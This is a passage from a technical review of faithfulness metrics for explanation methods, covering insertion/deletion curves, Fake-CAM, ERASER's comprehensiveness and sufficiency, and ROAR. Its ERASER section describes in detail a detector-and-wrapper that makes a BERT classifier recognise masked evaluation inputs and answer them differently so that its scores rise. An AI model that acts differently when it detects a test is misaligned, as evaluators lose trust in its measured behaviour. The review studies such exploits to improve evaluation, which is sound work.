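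|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FG-VCE | 0.566 | 0.149 | 0.417 | 0.457 | not reported |
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 | 0.424 | 0.433 | not reported |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.125 | 0.355 | 0.382 | not reported |
| EQO, no filter | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.642 | 0.822 | 97.1% |
| EQO, Value Matching | 0.590 | 0.121 | 0.469 | 0.422 | 0.1% |
| EQO, Inactivated Binary Matching | 0.626 | 0.093 | 0.533 | 0.458 | 0.1% |

With either filter, most of EQO's lead on insertion disappears, ρ returns to the range of the established methods, and the search almost never succeeds on a black image. Since the optimiser is otherwise the same, most of the original lead must have come from the kinds of activation the filter blocks. The filtered maps still beat the established methods on insertion. They may be better explanations, or the filter may leave a weaker form of the exploit in place.

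Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, as Blücher and colleagues recommend, would not have exposed the problem. Unfiltered EQO has by far the highest combined score in the table, because it gains much more on insertion than it loses on deletion.

A third version of the filter shows why one internal check is not enough. It stops activations from falling below their original values but lets them rise freely. On VGG16 its ρ was 0.424, close to that of the established methods, yet the black image could still be made to produce 95.2% of the requested classes. On ResNet-50 the figure was only 0.1%, so how well the filter prevents this depends on the architecture.

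Zhang and McMillan acknowledge limits to these checks. Setting channels to zero can put the network into an internal state that never occurs naturally, the same objection people raise to blacking out pixels. Replacing channels with their average values sometimes gave ratios above 1, and they did not try activation patching, which copies in activations from a run on another input. There is also no value of ρ above which a map counts as wrong, so the ratio can only rank methods.

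The transformer has no channels of this kind, so they masked image patches instead. Measured this way, ρ was 0.453 for EQO, slightly lower than for two established methods, AttnLRP (0.467) and SLOC (0.462). EQO's score fell to 0.397 when they added the Value Matching filter, but the main evidence against EQO on transformers comes from the black-input test and changes in the activations.

They showed that the exploit works on insertion tests that fill the gaps with zeros, a solid colour or a blurred copy of the photograph. They did not attack tests that use more realistic content, which they say may limit the exploit.

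### The case for optimising the curves

Other researchers see direct optimisation as the obvious way to make good maps. Walker, Jha and Ewetz (2025), in *Metric-Driven Attributions for Vision Transformers*, ask why nobody generates attributions using the metrics that judge them. Their method starts from a blurred image and repeatedly reveals whichever patch raises the model's confidence most, until confidence reaches 90% of its original value. It then orders the remaining patches with a similar search based on deletion. For text, *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) uses beam search, which extends several promising rankings at once. It concludes that if removal scores are the measure of quality, there is no reason not to search directly for the best-scoring explanation.

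Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, give the fullest version of this argument. They reason that if faithfulness, as defined by the insertion and deletion curves, is desirable, then optimising the area under those curves is a principled way to produce good attributions. They add that the curves generalise the familiar goal of finding a small set of features that preserves the model's output. Scoring well on the curves means doing this for every set size at once.

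They also prove that a single ranking can achieve this if the best feature sets are nested. The best set of size k contains the k features that best preserve the model's output, and the sets are nested if each contains the one before it. In that case, for every k, the top k features in the ranking with the highest insertion score form the best set of that size. They acknowledge that this condition is unrealistic for many models, but point out that anyone who shows a single heat map already assumes something like it.

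Their method, Ra-NEM, trains a second network to produce the maps. This network reads the frozen classifier's internal activations and gives every pixel a score. Training then repeats three steps:

1. Add random noise to the scores, so that training explores nearby rankings, and pick a random number k.
2. Keep the top k pixels and replace the others with zeros, noise or a blurred copy of the photograph.
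3. Measure the classifier's confidence in its original class, and adjust the second network to raise it.

After training on 10,000 images, the second network produces a map in a few milliseconds. Møller and colleagues compared Ra-NEM with eight other methods on 1,000 other ImageNet photographs, subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score and averaging the result over four classifiers. Ra-NEM scored highest, at 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE. It came first on three of the classifiers but fifth on VGG16, where it scored 0.395 and RISE scored 0.532.

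Møller and colleagues ran several further checks, and Ra-NEM did well on all of them, but none of these checks would reliably detect the failure that Zhang and McMillan found.

- **Randomised weights.** When they randomised the classifier's weights, Ra-NEM's maps changed almost completely, with an average rank correlation of 0.051 between the old and new maps. An exploit would probably pass this check too, because it depends on how one particular set of weights responds to strange patterns. For Ra-NEM the check is especially easy to pass, since the second network takes its input from the activations that the random weights have scrambled.
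- **Small changes to the input.** Ra-NEM's maps were the most stable when they added slight noise to the photograph. This check could catch an erratic search, but an exploit that works in the same way on similar images would be stable as well.
- **The smallest change that flips the prediction.** On a ResNet-50, replacing the top-ranked 16.8% of the image with zeros was enough on average to change the predicted class, compared with 24.2% for RISE. This is another removal test, and it uses a replacement value from Ra-NEM's training.
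- **Other replacement values.** On ConvNeXt, Ra-NEM led RISE and Integrated Gradients whether the test used noise, zeros or blur. Ra-NEM had trained with all three. Unfiltered EQO also kept a large lead over its filtered version with both zeros and blur.

Ra-NEM may not have the same fault as EQO. A network that must produce maps for thousands of images in one pass has less freedom than a search that takes 500 gradient steps on each photograph. Ra-NEM also trains with pixels that are either fully shown or fully hidden, so it can't use the partly transparent patterns that EQO drew on black images. Its weak result on VGG16 shows that it does not always come close to the highest possible score. But Møller and colleagues did not compare internal activations or try blank inputs, so the question remains open. Researchers could investigate it directly by computing ρ for Ra-NEM, which requires only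 a map and access to the classifier's channels.

The disagreement depends on what a faithful map should describe. If it should show which pixels make this classifier most confident when everything else is blank, EQO's maps are excellent and there is no exploit. But most people who ask for an explanation want to know why the model made its prediction on the original photograph. For that purpose, the argument of Møller and colleagues fails at its first step, because EQO raises the score while making the maps less informative about that prediction.

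In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) also train a network to optimise the insertion and deletion scores, but they warn that doing so pixel by pixel could exploit fine-grained artefacts and weaknesses of the classifier. They therefore rank whole squares of the image during training, between 8 and 32 pixels wide, and vary the size and position of the grid so that the network can't tune its maps to one layout. They also penalise isolated peaks in the map. Walker and colleagues restrict the search in a similar way by ranking patches.

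These restrictions make sense because a few hundred squares can form far fewer strange patterns than fifty thousand pixels. Schinagl and colleagues also report better results on metrics they did not optimise, though they concede that the scores they did optimise are still proxies with known weaknesses. There is not yet an internal check to determine how coarse the squares must be to prevent the exploit.

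### A high score from an almost untouched image

EQO's exploit relies on images unlike any in the training data, so realistic replacement values might prevent it. But a map can also get an excellent score by leaving the image almost unchanged. Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* with a deliberately useless method called Fake-CAM. Its map is 1 at every pixel except the top left one, where it is 0.

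They aimed it at two scores that researchers often used for Grad-CAM and its relatives. Both multiply the photograph by the map and run the model on the result. Average drop is the mean percentage by which confidence falls, with any rise counted as zero. Average increase is the percentage of photographs on which confidence rises. On a ResNet-50 and all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, Fake-CAM beat the strongest real method in the comparison, Score-CAM, on both:

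| Score | Fake-CAM | Score-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop (low is good) | 0.38 | 8.61 |
| Average increase (high is good) | 47.54 | 46.00 |
| Insertion (high is good) | 38.72 | 54.16 |
| Deletion (low is good) | 38.06 | 13.33 |

Multiplying a photograph by this map blackens a single corner pixel, so confidence hardly changes and the average drop is almost zero. The average increase is close to 50% because such a small change is about as likely to raise confidence as lower it, and the score counts how often confidence rises, regardless of how much.

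Poppi and colleagues write that Fake-CAM beat the real methods on both average drop and average increase for all six networks they tested. But their results show two exceptions: Score-CAM had the higher average increase on ResNet-101 (47.93 against 43.98) and ResNeXt-101 (47.70 against 42.43). Fake-CAM's average drop was close to zero on every network, which is enough to show that this score can be gamed.

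Insertion and deletion expose Fake-CAM because they depend on the order of the pixels, and Fake-CAM gives nearly all pixels the same saliency value. Its insertion and deletion scores are almost equal, as they would be for a random ranking. More realistic replacement values would not improve average drop or average increase, since a photograph with one black pixel is already realistic.

As a repair, Poppi and colleagues combine three quantities into one score, called ADCC:

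ADCC = 3 / (1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/(1 − average drop)).

Coherency measures how similar the map stays when the method runs again on the masked photograph, and complexity measures how much of the image the map highlights. ADCC is a harmonic mean, so it is close to zero whenever one of its terms is, and one of those terms is 1 minus complexity. Fake-CAM highlights nearly everything, so its complexity is almost 1 and its ADCC is 0.01 out of 100, compared with 78.14 for Score-CAM.

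ADCC penalises Fake-CAM because its maps are large, but a small map can also be misleading. A search like EQO finds small sets of pixels that keep confidence high, which would give it good values for both complexity and average drop. Only poor coherency could then lower its ADCC score, and a method can be perfectly coherent without being faithful, as Fake-CAM showed by scoring 100 for coherency.

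## ERASER: a model that behaves differently on masked text

EQO changed the explanations without changing the model. A developer can also keep the explanations and change how the model responds to the test. Researchers demonstrated this on *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a widely used benchmark for models that classify text. *ERASER* combines seven datasets in which people marked the words or sentences that support the right answer. The tasks range from judging whether a film review is positive to determining from a clinical trial report whether a treatment had an effect.

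ERASER scores a model both on its answers and on the words it highlights as its reasons. Some of the scores measure plausibility by comparing these highlights with ones made by people. To measure faithfulness, DeYoung and colleagues proposed two removal tests, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but only as a starting point. They said that how to measure faithfulness was still an open question.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

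Let f(x) be the model's confidence in the label it predicts for the full text x. Let e be the highlighted words, and x∖e the text that remains after deleting them. The two scores are:

- comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x∖e)
- sufficiency = f(e) − f(x)

High values are good for both. (DeYoung and colleagues define sufficiency with the opposite sign, so that low values are good.)

For example, suppose a model classifies "I like this movie. The acting is great." as a positive review with confidence 0.7, and the explanation highlights "like" and "acting is great". Its confidence is 0.8 given only those words and 0.4 given only the remaining words, "I this movie. The". Comprehensiveness is then 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, and sufficiency is 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1.

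Unlike pixels in a photograph, words can be deleted from a text, so this test needs no replacement value. The shortened text is still out-of-distribution, however, because people don't write film reviews like "I this movie. The".

Many attribution methods score every word instead of choosing a few. For these, DeYoung and colleagues average each metric over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words, and report the result for a random ranking as a control. In their first comparison, LIME had the best comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets. LIME also works by deleting words, so it may have had the same kind of advantage that RISE has on the deletion test.

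The two scores can never add up to more than 1, because f(x) cancels out:

comprehensiveness + sufficiency = f(x) − f(x∖e) + f(e) − f(x) = f(e) − f(x∖e).

Both remaining terms are confidences between 0 and 1, so their difference is at most 1. It reaches 1 only if the model's confidence in the label is 1 when it gets the highlighted words alone and 0 when it gets the rest.

The cancellation also shows how vulnerable the scores are to gaming. The full text determines the label and usually the highlights, but the model's confidence on it has no effect on the sum. The sum depends only on the model's outputs for two masked texts. Ordinary training constrains those outputs no more than it constrains the output at (0,1) in the example with four models.

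### A detector and a wrapper

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, set these outputs directly. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimise it. Their method has two parts. The first is a detector, a second model that classifies each incoming text as one of the following:

- an original text;
- the highlighted words from a text that the model labelled y;
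- the leftover words from a text that the model labelled y.

With two possible labels this gives five classes. To train the detector, they take every training text in all three versions. The second part is a wrapper around the original model, which chooses the output according to the detector's answer:

1. For an original text, it returns the original model's output unchanged.
2. For highlighted words from a text labelled y, it returns a confidence of 1 in y.
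3. For leftover words from a text labelled y, it returns a confidence of 0 in y and gives all the confidence to another label.

In the film example, the model still outputs 0.7 for the full review. The wrapper outputs 1 for the highlighted words and 0 for the leftover words, so comprehensiveness rises to 0.7 and sufficiency to 0.3. Their sum is 1, the highest possible value, although the explanation has not changed.

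Hsia and colleagues tested the wrapper on five of the ERASER datasets. Both the classifiers and the detectors were BERT models, a family of transformers that was standard for classifying text. The explanation was always the top 10% of the tokens, the words and word fragments that such models take as input. The attributions came from attention weights, Integrated Gradients, LIME or a random ranking, and each combination of classifier and attribution method had its own detector. These are some of the results:

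| Dataset and attribution | Comprehensiveness, before → after | Sufficiency, before → after | Detector accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movies, attention | 0.18 → 0.89 | −0.11 → −0.09 | 93.3% |
| BoolQ, Integrated Gradients | 0.03 → 0.73 | 0.00 → 0.25 | 99.3% |
| BoolQ, LIME | 0.09 → 0.73 | 0.08 → 0.26 | 99.8% |
| Evidence Inference, LIME | 0.16 → 0.66 | −0.15 → 0.14 | 88.9% |
| MultiRC, LIME | 0.31 → 0.77 | −0.23 → −0.04 | 90.9% |
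| FEVER, random | 0.04 → 0.91 | −0.24 → −0.15 | 91.5% |

The most damaging result is on FEVER, where random highlights, which contain no information about the model, score 0.91 on comprehensiveness with the wrapper, while LIME scores 0.09 without it. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, the wrapped LIME explanations reach the maximum sum of 1 after rounding. The classifier they explain is poor, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 58.4 out of 100.

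Some of the published scores look like copying errors. The rows for random highlights on Movies and BoolQ are identical in every score, and the attention and Integrated Gradients scores on FEVER repeat those for Evidence Inference. These duplicates also affect the averages that Hsia and colleagues report for Movies and BoolQ. The main finding doesn't depend on them, because comprehensiveness rises sharply in all the other rows too.

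Sufficiency improved much less. On Movies, the original classifier was about 99% confident on full reviews, so sufficiency, which can't exceed 1 − f(x), could reach at most about 0.01. It fell slightly in two cases, from −0.08 to −0.09 for Integrated Gradients on Movies and from −0.16 to −0.18 for attention on MultiRC. The detector's mistakes probably explain these drops. If the detector assigns highlighted words to the wrong label, the wrapper gives the right label a confidence of 0, which is the worst possible result for sufficiency.

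Detector accuracy ranged from 77.5% to 99.8% across all 20 combinations. Hsia and colleagues found that the detectors recognised 99% of the original texts on average, so most of the mistakes were on masked texts and predictions on the original texts stayed almost the same. The classifier's F1 score did not change on three datasets and fell by at most 1.5 points on MultiRC and FEVER.

The explanations also stay the same if the attribution method needs only the original text, as attention does. LIME, however, runs the model on many incomplete texts, and the wrapper may interfere with those too. To keep LIME's explanations unchanged, the developer may have to compute them with the unwrapped model. Earlier work had shown that developers can manipulate explanations, but here the aim is to change only the score.

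The wrapper also reverses the meaning of comprehensiveness. A high score is supposed to show that the leftover words contain little evidence for the predicted label. But the wrapper can give "positive" a low probability only after its detector has inferred from those words that the full review was positive. When the highlights are random, the choice of deleted words gives no clue to the label, so the high score depends on evidence that is still in the leftover words.

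### Whether a fixed model solves the problem

The exploit requires control of the model. If a benchmark's organisers supply the model and competitors submit only attributions, competitors cannot change how the model computes f(e) and f(x∖e), so they cannot use the wrapper. This is a strong argument against taking the result as proof that all comparisons of attribution methods are worthless. Much language-model research does compare methods on the same public model, such as Llama or Mistral.

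A random control on the same model would also expose the simplest version of the trick. In the FEVER example, one set of random highlights scores 0.91, and another should score about the same because the detector doesn't distinguish between them. A detector trained on a real method's highlights might respond only to that method's pattern. The control would then score low, and the exploit would go undetected. Hsia and colleagues trained a separate detector for each method, so their results don't show how often this would happen.

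However, ERASER evaluates each model together with its highlights, rather than comparing attributions for one fixed model. DeYoung and colleagues wanted to encourage models that give better reasons. Outside research, a company may also supply both a model and the explanations of its decisions, as a bank might for refused loans. An auditor might find a separate detector by inspecting the system, but a developer can get a similar effect by training a single model.

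Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2021), in *UNIREX*, do this openly, as a way to make explanations more faithful. They add two penalties to the usual training objective. One discourages the classifier from being confident in the right label when the highlighted words are missing, and the other encourages confidence when only those words are present. These are the same two outputs that the wrapper sets by hand. On SST, a set of sentences from film reviews, the results were:

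| Training and highlights | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, Integrated Gradients | 0.119 | −0.258 | 93.8% |
| Added penalties, Integrated Gradients | 0.292 | −0.171 | 93.0% |
| Added penalties, random highlights | 0.171 | −0.327 | 94.1% |

This kind of training is defensible if the classifier learns to rely on the highlighted words in full texts, because this makes the explanation true by changing the model to fit it. But the two penalties act directly only on incomplete texts, so the classifier could also satisfy them, and improve its scores, by learning to behave differently on those texts.

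The results for random highlights suggest that a model could learn separate habits for masked and unmasked text. On the model trained with the penalties, random highlights scored higher on comprehensiveness than Integrated Gradients did on the ordinary model, though the gap is not much larger than the variation between training runs. They scored worse on sufficiency, so the two scores together did not favour them. Ordinary training with these penalties is clearly a much weaker exploit than the wrapper.

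Chan and colleagues also tested the SST classifiers on tasks they weren't trained on. On a hate-speech dataset, the classifier trained with penalties and Integrated Gradients had an F1 score of only 10, yet its comprehensiveness was 0.219, compared with 0.135 for the ordinary classifier. The researchers conclude that faithfulness carries over to new tasks even when accuracy doesn't. This could be right, since a bad prediction can have a faithful explanation. But the result would be the same if the classifier had learned to lose confidence on any task when certain words are missing.

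### Comparing scores across models

Models can differ widely on these tests even when nobody has trained them to score well. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, tried every order of removing the words from short restaurant and business reviews. They scored each order with a version of comprehensiveness that averages the drop in the model's confidence as the words are removed one by one. The best possible score was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 is close to perfect for the first model and poor for the second.

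Apart from any strange behaviour on incomplete texts, a model that depends on many words will score lower than one that depends on a few, however good the explanation is. Edin and colleagues illustrate this with two linear models that each take four features, all equal to 1. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. A perfect explanation ranks the features from largest weight to smallest. Removing them in that order lowers the first model's output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 in turn, an average of 0.75. For the second model the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90.

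They found eleven studies at leading conferences and journals that compared such scores across models. Their repair rescales each score to the range that is possible for the particular model and text:

normalised score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible).

Trying every order takes too long for ordinary texts, so they estimate the two limits with beam search. Rescaling often changed which model appeared to have the most faithful explanations. For comprehensiveness on news articles, the rank correlation between the model rankings before and after rescaling was only 0.25. The ranking of attribution methods within one model changed much less, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.99.

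This supports the case for keeping the model fixed, since comparisons within one model are barely affected by this problem. But a stable order can still be wrong. EQO, for example, gamed the insertion score without changing the classifier.

### How researchers score language models now

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are still regularly used. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) computes both for the top 10% to 50% of tokens to study how removing attention layers from a language model affects its explanations. This compares different models, so a change in the scores may reflect a change in which scores are possible as well as a change in faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counts how often the predicted label changes instead of measuring confidence, and includes a control that removes the same number of tokens at random.

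Researchers have adapted the tests for models that write text. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) replaces sentences of the prompt with tokens that normally mark the end of a text, and records how far the probability of the original output falls. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) lets the model write a new text from the altered prompt, and uses another model to check whether the new text still supports the original sentence. However, a language model can often write a plausible text from memory without the evidence. Removing the evidence then has little effect, even if the model used it the first time.

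Masked prompts can be very unusual for general-purpose language models. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured this for a version of Google's Gemma-2b trained to follow instructions. They counted an altered sentence as out-of-distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. Replacing the important words with a token for masked or unknown words put between 93% and almost 100% of the sentences out of distribution. Deleting the words put 20% to 81% out of distribution, depending on the attribution method.

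A copy of Gemma trained to classify these sentences gave very different results, with no more than about 2% out of distribution for any type of removal. This does not prove that the copy behaves sensibly on incomplete text, because training it as a classifier may have made it worse at estimating how probable a sentence is.

They instead have a second language model fill the gaps with fluent text that changes the predicted label. The best attribution method is the one that requires the fewest changed words. Even for the instruction-following model, only about 1% to 11% of these rewritten sentences were out of distribution. More natural text would also make the wrapper harder to build, and Hsia and colleagues acknowledge that their detector might fail on it. But the method shares a weakness with Zhu and colleagues' FUD. If the second model replaces "great" with "awful", the prediction may change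 because of the new word, regardless of how much the old one mattered.

Another approach uses "soft" scores, in which the evaluator keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution and sets the internal representation of the other words to zero. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* shows that these scores are simple to exploit, because assigning larger attributions keeps more words. On film reviews with Llama, random attributions kept 80 words on average, compared with 18 for Integrated Gradients, and had the better soft sufficiency score (0.132 against 0.089).

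The paper's fix is to raise every attribution to a power α, chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share of the words. This preserves each method's ranking but removes the reward for large numbers. Random attributions then had the lowest average sufficiency on both Llama and Mistral, but they still beat at least two real methods on comprehensiveness for each model. In the sufficiency and comprehensiveness curves for one dataset, the real methods outperformed random attributions only when the test kept or removed roughly half of the words or more. Either the methods rank the most important words badly, or the model needs a lot of context before any single word makes a difference.

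Using equal numbers of words makes the comparison fairer, but a sentence with half of its word representations set to zero is still unlike normal text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore also requires, in its definition of faithfulness, that the test alter inputs only in ways that occurred during the model's training.

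## ROAR: removing features and retraining the model

Removal tests give a model inputs unlike those it was trained on. To fix this, Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2018 training a new model on the altered inputs and measuring its accuracy. They called this test ROAR, short for RemOve And Retrain.

ROAR still has a good reputation. Sarpong and Commey call it one of the more defensible measures of faithfulness because it controls for the change in distribution. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses ROAR as the more rigorous test of a new method.

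### The procedure

ROAR starts with a trained classifier and an attribution method. It then has five steps:

1. Compute a map for every training image and every test image, and rank the pixels of each image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked share of pixels, for example 30%, with the mean value of each colour channel.
3. Train a new network of the same design, from random starting weights, on the altered training images. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
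4. Train four more networks in the same way and average the five accuracies.
5. Repeat everything for other shares (10%, 50%, 70% and 90%) and for control rankings made without the model.

If a map ranks the important pixels highest, removing them should leave the new networks little to learn from, so lower accuracy indicates a better map. Hooker and colleagues used two controls, a random ranking and an edge detector.

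The case for retraining rests on an experiment with random pixels. A ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 76.68% on untouched ImageNet photographs. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels reduced the same network's accuracy to 0.5%, but a network trained on such images reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify the photographs, but the original network couldn't use it. The drop to 0.5% was a real effect of replacing the pixels, as Hase and colleagues would point out, but it made the loss of information look much larger than it was.

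### A check with sixteen features

Hooker and colleagues also tried ROAR on artificial data where they knew which features were informative. Each example has 16 features:

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10, with label 1 if z > 0 and 0 otherwise.

Here z is the signal, η is a disturbance shared by all the features, and ε is random noise. The vectors a and d stay fixed across the dataset. Only the first four entries of a are non-zero, so only four features contain the signal.

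Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and removed features in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as it would for a good ranking. When they retrained the model, accuracy stayed level until all the uninformative features, 75% of the total, were gone. They take this as evidence that ROAR detects a bad ranking when the test without retraining doesn't.

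But the linear model may depend on the "uninformative" features. Take a smaller version with three features, each measured with a little noise: x1 = z + η, x2 = 2z + η and x3 = η. The best linear model is roughly x2 − x3, which cancels the disturbance η. It uses x3, which contains no signal, and ignores x1, which contains some. Replacing x3 with its mean of zero lowers this model's accuracy from almost 100% to about 85%. Retraining without x3 brings accuracy back to almost 100%, because the new model can use x2 − x1 instead.

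The same thing generally happens with 16 features, where least squares gives weight to the 12 signal-free features to cancel η. The quick fall without retraining then correctly shows what the original model depends on. ROAR passes the check only if the right answer is the set of features that contain information about the label, whether or not the model uses them.

### Most methods did worse than random

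On real photographs, Hooker and colleagues tested three basic methods (the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation) as well as SmoothGrad and two variants of it, using 15 noisy copies of each image. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the maps before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. These are the accuracies after removing the top 90% of pixels, with the last two methods applied to plain gradients:

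| Ranking | ImageNet | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Edge detector | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

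All three basic methods did worse than both controls, except that Guided Backpropagation was slightly better than random at 10% removal on all three datasets. This exception appears in Hooker and colleagues' full results, although they write that all three methods did worse than random at every level of removal. Ordinary SmoothGrad was no improvement on the basic methods. On Birdsnap, a collection of bird photographs, removing the 90% of pixels ranked highest by SmoothGrad's gradient maps left accuracy at 65.02%, almost the same as on untouched images.

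SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, by contrast, were far better than random. The two are closely related, since the average of the squares equals the variance plus the square of the average. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered across the image. They left the explanation for the improvement to future research.

Losing to random is odd, because even a useless map should only tie with it. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* and attributed it to the sign of the scores. Suppose wheels appear in photographs of both cars and lorries but are stronger evidence for lorries. In a lorry photograph, the wheels get high positive scores, so ROAR removes them early. In a car photograph, they may get negative scores and rank last, so they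 stay. After the removal, a visible wheel reliably indicates a car, which makes the new network's task easier than the original one.

Consistent with this, Hooker and colleagues also found that squaring a single map, which makes large negative scores count as important, was enough to bring the basic methods slightly ahead of random. Squaring alone doesn't explain the much larger gains of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad.

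Cai and colleagues recommend ranking pixels by the absolute size of their scores, or keeping the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them. When they kept 10% of the pixels, Integrated Gradients came first on all three of their small datasets, as they had expected from theory. That agreement is weak support for the new test, because a benchmark is supposed to check such expectations. On handwritten digits, the ranking made little difference. Networks trained on the top 10% of pixels reached 98.99% accuracy, and those trained on the bottom 10% reached 97.02%.

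### Objections to retraining

An attribution map is supposed to explain one trained model, but ROAR measures the accuracy of different, retrained models. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of explanation metrics, notes that retraining tests therefore don't directly assess the original explanation of a prediction. Hooker and colleagues accept that the models differ, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original model too. If it doesn't drop, they argue, either those pixels weren't useful to the model or other pixels contain the same information.

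The reply is weakest when a model ignores some of the evidence in its data. Removing evidence that the original model never used can still lower the accuracy of a new model that would have used it. Conversely, accuracy can stay the same after removing evidence that the original model did use. In the earlier example with four models, x1 and x2 are always equal, so a retrained model can replace either with the other. Removing x1 and retraining leaves accuracy at 100% whether the original model was x1, x2, AND or OR. ROAR therefore can't distinguish the model x1 from the model x2, although the ordinary removal test could.

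To address this second problem, redundancy, Hooker and colleagues measure accuracy at many levels of removal, because accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy of the information is gone. They concede that this isn't enough for models that ignore some features entirely, such as simple decision rules. Those models would require recomputing the attributions after every round of retraining. They considered recomputing unnecessary for deep networks, and their experiments were too large to allow it.

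Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, found that recomputing attributions between rounds of masking does matter for text. In the review "The movie is great. I really liked it.", masking "great" leaves "liked", which is enough to identify the review as positive. Their version, Recursive ROAR, masks a tenth of the words, retrains the model, computes new attributions with the retrained model, and then masks the next tenth. On a dataset of medical records, plain gradients beat random masking only when Recursive ROAR was used.

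Madsen and colleagues also repeated the check with 16 features, using the linear model's weights as the attribution. Recursive ROAR matched the ideal curve, and ordinary ROAR fell short of it. However, after the first round, the attributions describe the retrained models, so the result is even weaker evidence about the original model. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluate explanations for a type of model and not for one trained instance.

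ROAR also requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets, including some that kept the top pixels, and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700. Each dataset needs attributions for all its training images, and ImageNet has 1.28 million. Madsen and colleagues consider the test infeasible for slow attribution methods such as SHAP. Cai and colleagues reduce the computation about a hundredfold by adjusting only the last layer of the original network, using 10% of the images and a tenth of the training time. This also has the advantage of leaving most of the explained model intact.

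### Less information, better score

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, ask whether a better ROAR score means that a map contains more information about the model. Their argument uses the data processing inequality, a result in information theory about mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

Let Z be the model's decision function, X the input and A the attribution map. Suppose someone produces a second map, A′, by processing A without looking at the model again. Blurring is one example. The inequality then gives

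I(Z; A′ | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X).

For a given input, the processed map can't contain more information about the model than the original map does. Neither can anything computed from the processed map and the input, including the mask and the altered image that ROAR uses for training.

A map can nevertheless lose information and get a better score. It takes only two features to see how. Suppose x1 always equals the label and x2 equals it 80% of the time. The model we want to explain uses either x1 or x2, with equal probability, and we don't know which. A faithful map ranks the feature that the model uses first, and so tells us which model we have, which is one bit of information. Now process this map by discarding it and always ranking x1 first. The new map contains no information about the model. ROAR removes the top-ranked feature and retrains:

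| Map | Accuracy if the model uses x1 | Accuracy if the model uses x2 | Average (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Always x1 first | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The uninformative map scores better because x1 is the better predictor of the label, even when the model doesn't use it. A random ranking would also average 90%, so the perfectly faithful map does no better than chance.

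### The advantage of blurry maps

Song and colleagues then tested whether simple processing improves ROAR scores in practice, using CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object), SVHN (house numbers) and CUB-200 (200 species of bird). They processed each map with either max-pooling, which replaces each score with the highest score in the surrounding 3 × 3 square, or a Gaussian filter, which replaces it with a weighted average of nearby scores. Both methods blur the map without using the model or the photograph. Max-pooling improved the ROAR score in 74 of 81 comparisons, and the Gaussian filter improved it in 76.

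*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had reported similar evidence earlier. The method it introduced, InputIBA, did slightly worse on ROAR than Grad-CAM and another method with smooth maps, but the difference disappeared when the researchers smoothed the InputIBA maps.

Blurring matters because neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so a network can learn to fill in scattered missing pixels from the ones around them. When a mask removes a solid area, everything in that area is lost. A blurry map gives neighbouring pixels similar scores, so its highest-ranked pixels tend to form solid areas.

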